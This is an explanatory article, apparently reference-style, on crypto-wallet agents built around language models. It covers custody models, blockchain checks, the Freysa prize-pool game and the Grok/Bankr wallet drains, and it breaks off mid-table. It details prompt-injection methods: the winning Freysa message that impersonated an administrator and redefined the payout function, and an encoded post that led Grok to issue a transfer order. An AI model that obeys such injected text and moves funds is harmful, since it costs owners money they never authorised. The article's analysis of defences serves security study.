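# Language-model agents that control cryptocurrency wallets: how they were manipulated, 2024 to 2026

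## How does a language model come to move money on a blockchain?

A wallet agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can trigger payments from a cryptocurrency wallet. Cryptocurrencies are digital currencies whose balances are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that a network of computers maintains with no bank in charge. Since 2024, developers have connected language models to blockchains and let them pay, trade and post on social media without a person approving each step. Some of these agents guard prize money in public games, some run accounts on X, and some trade for the people who fund them.

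Some language-model agents that control cryptocurrency wallets have sent money where their owners did not want it to go. Sometimes strangers persuaded the model to make the payment, and sometimes the model made a mistake without being attacked. A common account of these losses is that the blockchain worked correctly each time and recorded a valid transaction that the owner had not wanted. Whether that is right depends on what a blockchain verifies before it moves funds, and on who could have stopped the payment after the model read the incoming text.

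### Addresses, keys, contracts and networks

A blockchain address works like an account number. Anyone can send funds to it, but sending funds from it requires its signing key, a secret number. Wallet software uses the key and the exact details of a transaction to compute a signature, a short string that every computer on the network can check against the address. If someone changes one digit of the amount, the check fails, and making a new signature that passes isn't feasible without the key.

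*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that possession alone gives control, much as with a banknote. The provider of an ordinary web service can restrict a program's credentials to certain operations and cancel them when something goes wrong, but a thief with a copy of a signing key has the same control as the owner.

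A smart contract is a program stored at its own address on the blockchain. It can hold funds, and it releases them only as its code prescribes. Smart contracts manage most tokens. Each contract keeps a table of addresses and balances, and it transfers tokens by lowering one balance and raising another. Creating a token costs little, which is why there are so many memecoins. These are tokens named after jokes, and their price depends almost entirely on attention.

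Ethereum, the largest network for smart contracts, has its own currency, ether (ETH). Base runs Ethereum-style transactions for lower fees and writes them to Ethereum in batches. Solana is independent of both and has its own currency and transaction format. The best-known wallet agents used Base or Solana, where fees are low enough for an agent to trade many times a day.

### What the model reads and how it acts

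A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it has no account, key or network connection. The agent is the software around the model that collects text for it, runs it, and acts on its output.

Everything the model reads before it acts is its context. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, split the context at time *t* into four parts:

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

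p_t is what users have typed, d_t is data from outside (a web page, a price, a reply on X), k is fixed background knowledge and h_t is the stored history of earlier interactions. The model M turns the context into probabilities over possible actions, P(a | c) = M(c), and the agent takes the most probable one. The result goes back into the context for the next round, so a message that enters the history today can still be there when the agent handles a different request next week.

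The model receives the four parts as one long run of text. Any label that marks a passage as the owner's or a stranger's is also text, which the model may weigh badly. This allows prompt injection, in which someone without authority over the funds writes words that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker can type them to the agent directly, plant them in a post or page that the agent will fetch, or get them into the stored history, which is called memory injection. In the notation above, each of these is a small addition to p, d or h that raises the probability of an action the owner never permitted.

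The model acts through tool calls. The developer gives it a list of functions, each with a name and the values it needs. A transfer function, for example, might need a recipient, an amount and a token. When the model writes a function's name and values in the required format, the surrounding code runs the function. The tool call is text, but its format is strict enough for a program to execute it without a person reading it.

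### One payment, from message to ledger

Suppose Bob runs an agent on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In a message on X, he asks it to send 1 ETH to Alice.

ElizaOS receives the message through the module that connects it to X. It adds the message to the context, along with the agent's character file (which describes its personality and behaviour), recent posts and whatever the memory module retrieves. The model takes all of this text as input and outputs a call, also as text, that gives the name of the transfer function, Alice's address, the amount and the network.

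Ordinary code carries out the remaining steps. The framework's Ethereum plugin builds a transaction. The ethereum.org page *Transactions* lists the fields: the sender, the recipient, the value, a sequence number that counts the sender's transactions (the "nonce"), an optional data field, and limits on the fee. The fee pays for computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units, which costs 0.0042 ETH at the page's example price of 200 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit. The plugin signs the transaction with Bob's key and broadcasts it. Computers on the network check it, and one of them puts it in a block. On the updated ledger, Bob has 1.0042 ETH less, Alice has 1 ETH more, and Bob's nonce is one higher.

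ElizaOS keeps private keys inside its plugins, where the model can't access them, and lets the model issue only high-level commands. That separation worked when Patlan and colleagues tested it, but their test agent still sent real ETH to an attacker's address because the plugin signs any transfer the model initiates.

A stranger could also ask for a payment, in a reply under one of the agent's posts. If the model responds with a transfer call, every later step is the same as it was for Bob, including a genuine signature from Bob's key. Telling the two requests apart would require code between the call and the key that checks the requester or the recipient against a list Bob wrote. This code is called a policy layer, and an agent has one only if somebody built it.

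Tokens make that code harder to write. In a token transfer, the transaction's recipient field holds the address of the token's contract. The address of the person getting the tokens appears only in the data field, alongside the amount and the bytes that identify the contract's transfer function. A rule that checked only the recipient field would check the same contract address for every transfer of a given token, whoever was getting the money.

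### What the network checks

Besu's *Transaction validation* lists the checks that Besu, one of the programs that run Ethereum nodes, applies to each transaction. The sequence number must be high enough, which stops anyone from replaying an old payment. The transaction must be well formed and name the right network. The sender, whose address the node works out from the signature, must be valid. The balance and gas limit must be sufficient. Besu runs these checks when a transaction joins the pool of pending transactions and again when it imports the block. At that point the sequence number must match exactly. The list also includes "permissions", which probably refers to Besu's ability to run private networks that admit only listed accounts. Either way, that check concerns which account is sending, not why it is sending.

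A transaction that calls a contract must also meet the contract's conditions. The network runs the code and undoes the changes if a condition fails, but the sender still pays for the gas. Solana also checks the signature and balance, but it prevents repeated transactions with a reference to a recent block instead of a counter.

None of these checks covers what the owner of the funds wanted, because the transaction has no field for that information. The network enforces an owner's wishes only if they were written into a contract in advance, which is possible for some wishes, such as a spending limit.

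When an agent signs a transaction, the signature proves that software with access to the key signed those exact bytes. Whether the owner had authorised the payment depends on what the owner had told the agent and agreed to, and the network checks none of that. *Transactions*, a page in Ethereum's own documentation, describes the signature as something that "confirms the sender has authorized this transaction" and treats it as proof against fraud. That wording fits a person who keeps a key and signs by hand, and the page defines an ordinary account as one "managed by a human".

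*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event on Base in which 3,505 agents traded ETH that users had put up. It reports that 99.9% of valid submitted transactions settled. A transaction counted as valid if the software could parse the model's output and the output passed the operators' own rules, so the figure excludes outputs that failed either test. The result suggests that the software carried out transactions reliably, but the 99.9% also includes any settled trades that users would have objected to.

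Settled transactions are also very hard to reverse. Once Ethereum has finalized a block, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. Base says its own transactions become final in stages, each safer than the last. A transaction enters a Base block within seconds and goes to Ethereum in a batch after about two minutes. After about twenty minutes, when the batch is 64 Ethereum blocks old, Base calls the blocks "in practice impossible to reverse".

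The owner has no procedure for recalling the money at any stage, including during those twenty minutes. A network fault could in principle drop or reorder a transaction in that time, although Base has never had to reorder blocks once they had gone to Ethereum. A bank can often recall a disputed payment, but on a blockchain the owner has to persuade whoever holds the funds to return them.

### Who can stop a payment

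If the network does not block unwanted payments, someone has to stop them earlier. Who can do that depends on custody, meaning who or what holds the key and under which rules it signs. Algithami sorts the links between agents and blockchains into five patterns: agents that only read data, agents that simulate or propose transactions, agents that execute under delegated authority, agents that sign autonomously, and groups of agents working together. For tracing a loss, it is more useful to classify these links by who can stop a payment.

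| Arrangement | How a payment happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The key lies in the agent's own files | The agent's software signs when the model makes the call | Whoever runs the software, by adding a policy layer or switching it off beforehand |
| A custodian signs on request | A company holds the key and signs when the agent's software sends a request | The custodian, until it signs |
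| A contract pays when the model calls a function | The contract's code releases funds if the call meets its conditions | Nobody, unless the code lets someone pause it or withdraw the funds |
| A person must co-sign | Software prepares the transaction and a person adds a signature | That person |

Bob's ElizaOS agent stores the key in its own files. Bob can turn the agent off before a malicious message arrives and watch the ledger afterwards, but he can't intervene in between. Anyone who copies the files can also steal the funds without involving the model.

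A custodian moves that risk to a company with more practice at guarding keys. Some custodians also split the key among several machines, so that breaking into one doesn't expose the whole key. Neither measure helps much when someone has fooled the model, because the request still comes from the agent's own software with the right credentials and looks the same whether the owner or a stranger prompted it. Protection then depends on the custodian's rules about amounts, recipients and frequency, and a custodian without such rules will sign the transaction.

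Contracts can be stricter because their conditions bind everyone, but they can also be looser than the owner supposes. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* recounts how Freysa, a prize-pool agent on Base, lost its pool when a player got the model to call the function that released it. If the only condition is that the model makes the call, the model's judgement is the only defence. A program still has to send the call to the blockchain and sign it, so this arrangement also involves a key, but the contract can limit what that key can do.

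In DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues explain, each user's ETH sat in a contract called a "vault", where the agent's side held a limited role. It could swap tokens in one set of trading pools, but could not withdraw funds, change the user's settings, transfer ownership or call other contracts. Code outside the blockchain checked each proposed trade against balances, position limits and a list of permitted tokens before submitting it. Users could pause their agent, withdraw ETH it had not yet spent, or force a sale in an emergency, but in normal operation they could not choose or veto individual trades. A stranger who fooled one of these agents could have caused it to make a bad trade, but the vault's rules left no way to send the money to an outside address.

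Co-signing requires a person to approve every payment, so its safety depends on whether that person can tell what they are approving. A transaction's data field is a string of bytes, so a co-signer may be approving something unreadable, which Ethereum developers call blind signing. A newer standard, ERC-7730, lets wallets translate the bytes into a plain sentence, such as a swap of 1,000 units of one token for at least a stated amount of another. Patlan and colleagues object that manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automation and should be a last resort. Their objection is fair for an agent that trades every few minutes, but much less persuasive for one that makes three large payments a month, where confirming takes the owner a minute and an error may lose everything in the wallet.

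### The agents in use

The most famous early case, Truth Terminal, was barely a wallet agent. It is a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built on the open Llama 70B model and let post on X, where it promoted a mock religion based on an old obscene internet meme. In October 2024 someone outside the project created a memecoin on the same theme, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and the bot's Solana address received nearly two million of the tokens as a gift. Patlan and colleagues, citing TechCrunch, put its portfolio at $37.5 million by December 2024. The press went on to call it the first AI millionaire.

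Ayrey controlled the wallet. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, from that October, treats the power to sign transactions as something the bot might one day get. IQ.wiki's *truth terminal* quotes Ayrey as writing that the wallet "is managed by me", that it would pass to a trust or similar body, and that its holdings would stay as they were until there was a transparent process for deciding. In January 2025, ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reported that a new foundation would manage the assets and that Ayrey and a financial committee were discussing how. All of this is Ayrey's own word at second hand, but his statements from before and after December 2024 agree. Truth Terminal moved other people's money by writing posts that made them want to buy. Ayrey had a hand in the posts too, and in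 CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* he describes selecting among branches of the model's output.

The $37.5 million also overstates what the wallet was worth, because it is a paper value, the number of tokens times the last price. The newsletter amistrongeryet illustrates the problem with an invented coin. Its creator issues 150,000,001 units and sells one to a friend for a dollar, which makes the rest worth $150 million on paper, though no buyer exists for them. Blockworks counted over 300 different tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet, most of them worthless, which strangers had sent as free advertising. One of the wallet's largest holdings, a token called SCOOP, fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million in a day.

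Bots built on ElizaOS are closer examples, because the framework is designed to let a model trade on its own. Patlan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these bots together managed over $25 million, and named two that post on X in the style of investors, Marc Aindreessen and DegenSpartanAI. The figure comes from the project behind ElizaOS and is presumably also a paper value.

Other agents trade when a user asks, like Bankr, which takes orders in plain language from posts on X. Makers of ordinary wallets have also added support for agents. The OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a toolkit that lets agents carry out transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets. The entry classifies the launch as a hazard and reports no harm so far.

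The clearest measure of scale in 2026 comes from DX Terminal Pro, where only language-model agents could place ordinary trades, so the count excludes the fixed-rule bots that have traded cryptocurrency for years. Barton and colleagues report about $20 million in trading volume over the 21 days and more than 5,000 ETH deployed. The software ran the model 7.5 million times, which led to roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, about one for every 25 runs, at an average of some $67 each. Barton and colleagues belong to the group that ran the event, though anyone can look up the trades on Base. Their figure covers one closed market with twelve memecoins and a single underlying model, so it is a lower bound on how much money language models were moving, not an estimate of the total.

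## How was Freysa talked into releasing its prize pool?

Freysa, a game that went online on Base at 9 p.m. UTC on 22 November 2024, gave a language model control of a pool of ether and one instruction, never to hand the money over. Anyone could pay to send the model a message arguing that it should. In less than a week, 195 players sent 482 messages. The first 481 failed, but the last led the model to call the function that released the pool. The sender, who played as p0pular.eth, received 13.19 ETH, worth $47,316 at the time.

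Outsiders can check much of this story because the team behind Freysa published the code and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any message. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison describes extracting from the site's source code a log that he thinks is the winning conversation. An Observable notebook appears to contain the same log, with the system prompt, seven failed messages and the model's replies to them, and the winning message.

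### The rule and the payout function

The developers gave the model a playful persona and told it that it controlled a wallet, that users would try to get money out of it, and that it had to decide whether to send any. They then forbade it to approve a transfer under any circumstances and told it that sending the money would be a failure, whatever anyone had told it.

The prompt also asked the model to assume that a financial team would act on its decision, but no such team existed. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's README file, an approval directly triggered a contract that sent the whole pool to whoever had written the message. Nobody reviewed the call and no code filtered the model's output, so the pool was protected only by the model's reading of a few sentences of English.

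The model could call two functions, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer. Players knew the name approveTransfer, and some used it in their messages. The system prompt in the log does not explain what either function does. The developers may have described them in the function definitions that a model usually receives with its prompt, but the log does not include these definitions.

All players wrote into one shared conversation. Messages could be up to 1,000 characters long, and the model read each one together with at least ten earlier ones, in a context window of more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments, not coins). Each player's text and each refusal therefore became part of the context for the next player. As far as the README summaries show, the agent learned only by rereading recent messages, though the developers advertised that it learned from every interaction.

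### What a message cost

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) gives the fee rules. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and the price could not exceed $4,500. Of every fee, 70% went into the pool. The price of message *n* was therefore

fee(n) = 10 × 1.0078^(n−1), up to $4,500

which doubles about every 89 messages. Message 482 comes to 10 × 1.0078^481, or about $420. The cap would have applied only from about message 788, so The Decoder is wrong to report that fees reached $4,500. It also gives $418.93 as the average cost of a message. That is close to the price of the last one, while the average over the whole game was about $110.

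Adding up all 482 fees gives

10 × (1.0078^482 − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

and 70% of that is about $37,000, some $10,000 less than the winner received. Part of the difference is the money the pool started with. Starlog and SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, another summary of the README, both give this as $3,000, which raises the total to about $40,000.

A rise in the price of ether probably explains another part of the gap. Players paid in ether, so the dollar value of what they had already paid moved with the market. Observers also recorded higher dollar prices than the formula gives. ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge*, written during the game, gives a price of $379 after 461 messages, where the formula gives $359. For the end of the game, The Block gives $449.22 and Willison $444.36. These figures fit a fee that the contract fixed in ether at the start, combined with a rise of roughly 6% in ether's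 price during the week. That rise would bring the pool to about $42,500, leaving nearly $5,000 unexplained. A larger starting sum or a gift to the pool would account for the rest, but neither README summary mentions one.

Whether a message was worth sending depended on its price, the pool and the sender's chance of winning. At the end, a $420 message stood against a prize of $47,316, so it broke even at a win probability of

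420 / 47,316 ≈ 0.9%

or roughly one chance in 110. The record at that point was no wins in 481.

The bet worsened much more slowly than the fee rose, because 70% of each fee went into the prize pool. When fees grow by 0.78% per message, all the fees so far add up to about 128 times the latest one, and 70% of that is about 90 times. The break-even probability therefore could not climb much above 1 in 90, or 1.1%, however long the game went on. It was 0.33% for the first message, which cost $10 against a $3,000 pool. The last player paid 42 times as much as the first but needed only about three times the chance of winning to break even.

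Players also got some of the fee back. The game's developers passed The Block an answer, written in Freysa's voice, saying that 15% went to the players and 15% towards future games. *What Is Freysa (FAI)?*, an explainer by the exchange Crypto.com, adds that the players' share was paid in FAI, a token tied to the project. If that already applied in the first game, the 195 players paid in about $53,000 and got back about $47,000 in ether and $8,000 in tokens at that day's price. As a group they would have roughly broken even, though one player got nearly all the money.

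The rules also covered a game that nobody won. A timer would restart with each message. If it ran out, the last sender would get 10% of the pool and the players would share the rest. ForkLog puts the start of the timer at the 150th message. Starlog and SourcePulse put it at 1,500 attempts, with an hour allowed between messages, but they summarise the same file and so don't confirm each other. If ForkLog is right, players had to keep the timer from running out for more than 300 messages, and the 10% gave them a reason to. Had it run out after message 482, the last sender would have received about $4,700. Each message would have earned about $88 of the remainder, if the split followed the number of messages, as Starlog describes. The first 280 messages or so had cost less than that, so early players stood to profit from the fees of later ones if the model never released the pool.

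### The failures and the message that won

The Block reports that some early players posed as security auditors, and that one wrote that approving the payment would help build trust between humans and AI. The seven failed attempts in the log come from the end of the game, when each attempt cost around $400.

One of these players argued that the system prompt forbade approving, but that the model's job was to decide, so it was allowed to decide to call the function. Another asked for the call as a symbolic gesture that would move no money. A third suggested that Freysa was failing its broader purpose by holding on to the pool. One wrote in French, praised the conversation as a work of art and invited the model to improvise. Another said they could not let anybody else win and repeated an offer of 5%, presumably a share of the prize. The remaining two didn't ask for money. One invited the model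 to dance, and the other toasted everyone spending the evening this way at $425 a turn. The model answered all seven with elaborate dance metaphors and declined whenever the money came up.

Most of these attempts tried to get around the rule without disputing the model's understanding of what the function did. The winning message instead accepted the rule and misdescribed the function. The player posed as an administrator opening a new session, told the model to respond only with a function call, and repeated that the treasury needed protecting. The player then described approveTransfer as the function for accepting incoming money and rejectTransfer as the one for outgoing money, and finally offered to contribute $100.

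Under that description, a guardian of the treasury should approve the transfer, because refusing would turn away a donation. The model called approveTransfer. No $100 arrived, and the function sent the entire pool to the author of the message, as it had always been programmed to do.

The message gave the model a new description of the function but could not change what the function did when called, and nothing checked that the description was accurate. Ordinary code could have confirmed that a deposit existed before acting on a request about one, or refused any call that moved money out. The developers had good reason to leave out such checks, because nobody could have won the prize with them in place.

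It is less certain than most retellings suggest that the new definition was what persuaded Freysa. The player who asked for a symbolic call also tried to redefine the function, and failed. The winning message differed in that it gave the function an everyday meaning instead of a mystical one, was written to look like text from the operators, and forbade any reply except the call. The ban on other text may have mattered a good deal. The recent conversation was full of refusals in one florid style, which made another such refusal likely, and the ban left no room to write one. One success isn't enough to tell how much each of these differences mattered. Outsiders also can't rerun the message on the same model, because the team never named the model, according to Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained*.

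### Later games and other prize-pool agents

The Freysa team ran five more games, and other companies copied the format. The blog of Plisio, a payment company, dates the first win to 30 November, but The Block had reported it a day earlier. The figures that come only from Plisio therefore deserve some caution. These are the player and interaction counts for Encyclopedia Galactica and the prize splits for that game and Act IV.

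| Game | Pool | Attempts | How it ended | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act I, November 2024 | $47,316 | 482 messages from 195 players | A player redefined the payout function | Public prompt, fee cap of $4,500 |
| Act II, about December 2024 | $12,920 | Unknown | A player won with a similar trick | Same task, fee cap of $20 |
| Act III, about December 2024 | $20,843 | Unknown | The model told a player "I love you" | Prompt hidden at first, fee cap of $200, 80% of fees to the pool |
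| Meme Engine | $15,632 | Unknown | A submission set off a test routine | Prize for the best submission, scoring rules secret |
| Encyclopedia Galactica | $6,842 | 880 interactions from 145 players | Several players shared the pool | Prize for contributions, scoring rules secret |
| Act IV, from February 2025 | Over $200,000 | Over 1,200 AI "Twins" | The most influential Twins shared the pool | Agents compete with each other, people watch |
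| King Arthur (Stormrae), results March 2026 | Over $28,000 | 64,526 prompts from 14,959 people | Five people succeeded | Solana, cheap prompts |

The first five Freysa games paid out a little over $103,000 in total. *Freysa*, onchainlu's newsletter article on the project's technology, gives the same figure.

For Act II the team cut the maximum fee to $20 because, it told The Block, the costs had scared people off. At most $14 of each fee then went to the pool, so filling it would have taken more than 900 messages if it started empty, or about 700 if it started at $3,000 again. The lower fee probably led to more attempts, and the model was persuaded again. Plisio describes a player who filled the conversation with role-play until the model took it for new instructions. If that is right, the player exploited the same weakness as in the first game, but more slowly, by getting the model to treat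 a player's text as the operators'.

Act III dropped the rule about money. Each player had five messages to get the model to say it loved them, and the developers revealed the system prompt piece by piece over seven days. Alea Research, which writes about crypto projects, credits the winner with patience and gradually building rapport. Hiding the prompt made the game harder for outsiders to judge. Willison had praised Act I because anyone could read its prompt, and he distrusts contests built around a hidden one.

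Alea Research and Crypto.com both describe a second model, the "guardian angel", that screens messages for manipulation before the main one answers. Neither gives a date for it, so it isn't clear which games it protected. Such a screen is limited because it is also a language model and has to judge the same hostile text. In the Meme Engine, where players submitted memes for the agent to score, Alea Research reports that the winner submitted a nonsense phrase in the form of a system command, which triggered the agent's test routine.

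The team put more effort into protecting the key. By early 2025, according to onchainlu, Freysa's key and signing software sat in a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. A committee had to approve code updates. These measures protect the pool from thieves and from the developers but, like a custodian's split key, they don't help once a player has fooled the model. onchainlu admires the design but acknowledges that the games exposed prompt manipulation as a weakness.

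In Act IV, players paid an entry fee of 0.1 ETH, later 0.09, for an AI Twin with its own wallet. The Twins argued with each other on a private social network for 18 days. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reports that the Twins earned points for influence among other Twins, for voting in polls and for recruiting new players. People could not post, but they could edit their Twin's biography to steer what it wrote. Rumours spread that an outsider had broken in and was planting prompts, perhaps through the news the Twins read. The team did not confirm this, and Bankless thought a Twin imitating a well-known hacker could explain the posts equally well.

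The largest game of the original kind came from another company, Stormrae. Its own press release (Stormrae, 2026) reports 64,526 prompts against King Arthur, an agent with a wallet on Solana, and presents that scale as a record. Five people got past the agent and received more than $28,000 between them. That is one success in about 12,900 prompts, compared with one in 482 for Freysa's first game. Seventy per cent of what players spent went to the prize pool, so if fees alone paid the winners, a prompt cost about 60 cents on average, compared with $110 for Freysa. People probably put less thought into a 60-cent message, so the two success rates are weak evidence of which model was harder to fool.

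*APort Vault* (2026) analyses a competition in which players tried to talk a payment agent at an online bank into paying someone outside its policy. The organisers offered $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for the three hardest of five levels, and nobody won the $5,000 in 853 attempts. Unlike Freysa, this agent had a policy layer that had to permit each payment.

The result is encouraging, but 853 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If each attempt had a 1 in 482 chance of succeeding, as a message did in Freysa's first game, the chance of all 853 failing would still be about 17%. The attempts also weren't independent, since nearly 98% of attempts across all levels came in one week in March and players may have copied each other.

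### What a paid game shows about ordinary agents

The most obvious difference is that everyone involved in Freysa had agreed to it. The operators had announced that whoever got the model to approve a transfer would keep the pool, and most of the pool was the players' own money. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, another of the monitor's AI-generated entries, classes the payout as an incident with harm to property and calls the transfer unauthorised. It was unauthorised in the sense that the system prompt forbade it.

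The operators also benefited from Freysa's loss. About 30% of the fees stayed outside the pool, though half of that may have gone back to players. By Plisio's figures, the FAI token rose some 6,000-fold between its first day and January 2025, then lost about 96% of its value by April 2026. In May 2025, Eternis AI, the company behind Freysa, disclosed $30 million in funding. By contrast, the owner of a trading agent that pays $47,000 to a stranger gets nothing in return. Freysa is therefore weak evidence that blockchains faithfully record payments wallet owners did not want, but much better evidence that a model can break a plain rule about money because of something a stranger wrote.

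The rule was also simple. Freysa never had a good reason to pay anyone, so refusing every request would have been correct. An agent that does useful work has to pay some people and refuse others, so an attacker using the same kind of message only has to make one payment look ordinary.

The game was probably riskier than everyday use because its players had the exact wording of the rule, the name of the payout function and a prize worth days of effort. An agent with a few hundred dollars and an unpublished prompt attracts less attention. Keeping the prompt secret offers little protection, though, because many agents run on open frameworks whose function names anyone can look up.

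The fees also limited repeated attempts. At $420 a message, nobody could afford to try a thousand variants, and the whole game had only 482 attempts. Messaging an agent that answers posts on X is free, so an attacker can break even with almost no chance of success per try, and a trick that works once in ten thousand tries is worth automating.

A low failure rate therefore protects an agent only for as long as few people are trying. If every hostile message has the same small chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

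1 − (1 − p)^n

At King Arthur's rate of one in 12,900, an agent that reads 10,000 hostile messages has about a 54% chance of paying out at least once. A single call emptied Freysa's entire pool. Real attackers also learn from earlier failures, so assuming a constant *p* probably understates the risk.

Prize-pool games also don't test attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, because players write directly to the model and are identified to it as players. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, in which competitors attacked agents in 44 simulated workplaces. The organisers paid for many successful attacks, not only the first, and let competitors plant instructions in log files and other data that the agents read. An agent that regularly reads posts or web pages is continually exposed to that kind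 of text, which people can write without paying, registering or identifying themselves as players.

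## How did public posts move tokens out of Grok's wallet?

On 4 May 2026 a stranger used a post on X to get 3 billion tokens out of a wallet tied to the account of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. The tokens were DebtReliefBot (DRB), a memecoin on Base. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated monitor entry, puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. Unlike Freysa's players, the stranger paid no fee and had not been invited to try.

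Grok can't make payments itself. It wrote a public reply, and Bankr, a separate service that carries out transactions people ask for in posts, treated the reply as an order. The weakness came from the way Bankr ties wallets to X accounts, and someone had exploited it 14 months earlier.

### How Bankr takes orders from posts

A Bankr user tags @bankrbot in a post and asks it in everyday language to make a transaction, for example to buy $100 of a token or send tokens to another X account. Bankr's software, which is built on a language model, determines the transaction and carries it out.

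The user doesn't need a wallet beforehand. Privy, the company that supplied Bankr's wallets, creates one as soon as an X account interacts with the bot, according to its case study *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025). Privy manages the wallet on its servers, ties it to the X account and lets Bankr carry out transactions for the user. The user can sign in to Bankr's website with the same X login to see and manage the wallet.

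In practice, a Bankr wallet works more like a custodian that signs transactions requested in X posts. Base's documentation nevertheless calls it "self-custodied", which usually means that only the user holds the key. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that it holds no keys and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, so under Bankr's rule a post from an account can spend from that account's wallet.

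Bankr's rule is tolerable for most people, because only someone with their password can post under their name. In spring 2025 the newsletter writer mleejr pointed out in *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that only X credentials protected Grok's growing wallet, and asked whether xAI would keep the account secure. Nobody needed to break into the account, because Grok answers people who tag it, and they can often get it to write roughly what they ask for. Anyone on X could therefore influence what Grok posted, and Bankr's rule let them use those posts to spend Grok's money.

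### How Grok came to own a memecoin

xAI opened Grok to questions from X users in early March 2025. On 7 March a user called domin asked it to name a token. According to the Chinese-language news site BlockTempo, domin also told Bankr to launch the token once Grok had answered. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, and Bankr launched it through Clanker, an automated service that creates tokens on Base and sets up a market for them.

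At the time, Bankr launched tokens only for accounts that held 5 million Bankr tokens, worth about $1,600, and Grok's wallet didn't have enough. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that someone from Bankr's community sent the missing tokens. This transfer from an outsider let Grok's account launch tokens on the wallet's first day.

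Bankr treated Grok as the token's creator, and Clanker pays creators a share of trading fees. Clanker puts a new token's whole supply into a pool on Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts, and traders pay a 1% fee to buy from the pool or sell to it. BlockTempo says the creator gets 40% of that fee, or 0.4% of each trade, while The Block puts it at 0.25%. The fees arrive in both currencies of the pair, so Grok's wallet collected DRB as well as ether.

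Grok's wallet held 1.2% of all DRB by about the end of March 2025, according to mleejr. DefiLlama's *DebtReliefBot (DRB)* lists a supply of 100 billion, so that share was about 1.2 billion tokens. The 3 billion that left the wallet in May 2026 were 3% of the supply. The additional tokens probably came from another year of trading fees, though anyone could have sent the wallet more.

The token, DRB, did well partly because Grok kept posting about it. According to BlockTempo, Bankr launched the token, but Grok continued to say that it had created DRB on its own, and buyers took it as the first token made by Grok. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that its market value peaked at $38 million within three days. By mid-March the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in fees, and mleejr reported that the total was approaching $1 million by the end of the month.

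DRB launched in spring 2025. Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* wrongly dates its creation to a few weeks before the 2026 theft. Peaster and The Block were writing about the token in March 2025, ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* dates domin's request to 7 March, and DefiLlama dates the token's highest price to 12 March 2025.

### The first theft

Peaster reports that later on 7 March, the day of the launch, a user got Grok to send away about 4 ETH of its trading fees. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, explained in a post that anyone can trigger the payout of a creator's fees to the creator's wallet, and that somebody did this for Grok. This moved the fees from Clanker's system, where Grok's posts had no effect, to its Bankr wallet, where its posts could transfer them. Someone then tricked Grok into sending them on.

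Bankr responded by ignoring Grok, whose replies had by then led to 17 token launches, including DRB. The founder told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", which was a fair assessment. While Bankr ignored it, Grok could not spend anything by posting, but its fees continued to accumulate.

The loss attracted little attention. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) found no evidence of harm and classified the episode as background information. Neither that entry nor The Block's report, one of the articles it lists, mentions the 4 ETH. Someone relying on these two accounts would have concluded that Bankr had only stopped a flood of silly tokens, and would not have known that it had also closed a way to steal.

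### The transfer of 4 May 2026

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest reconstruction. Grok's wallet held a membership token for Bankr Club, Bankr's programme for heavy users. The token was an NFT, a unique item that a smart contract assigns to one address, and it reportedly gave the wallet wider rights to make transfers. The stranger then addressed a post to Grok that contained an encoded payment instruction. Grok decoded it and posted the instruction in plain English in a reply that tagged @bankrbot. Bankr treated the reply as a request from an account with a wallet and sent the 3 billion DRB to the stranger's address.

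John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier and block number, so anyone can look up the payment on Base. The recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, and the X account behind the attack disappeared within minutes. John and BeInCrypto value the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. At DRB's peak in March 2025, the same tokens would have been worth about $1.1 million. Both figures are paper values. Cryptoast reports that the price collapsed after the attack, so the sale probably brought in less than $174,000.

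Each part of the chain did something it does every day for harmless reasons, but some parts are much better documented than others.

| Step | Ordinary purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A membership token sits in Grok's wallet | Gives heavy users more features | Reports disagree about who sent it and what it did |
| A stranger posts an encoded message to Grok | People often ask chatbots to decode or translate text | The post is gone, and its form is known only from other people's descriptions |
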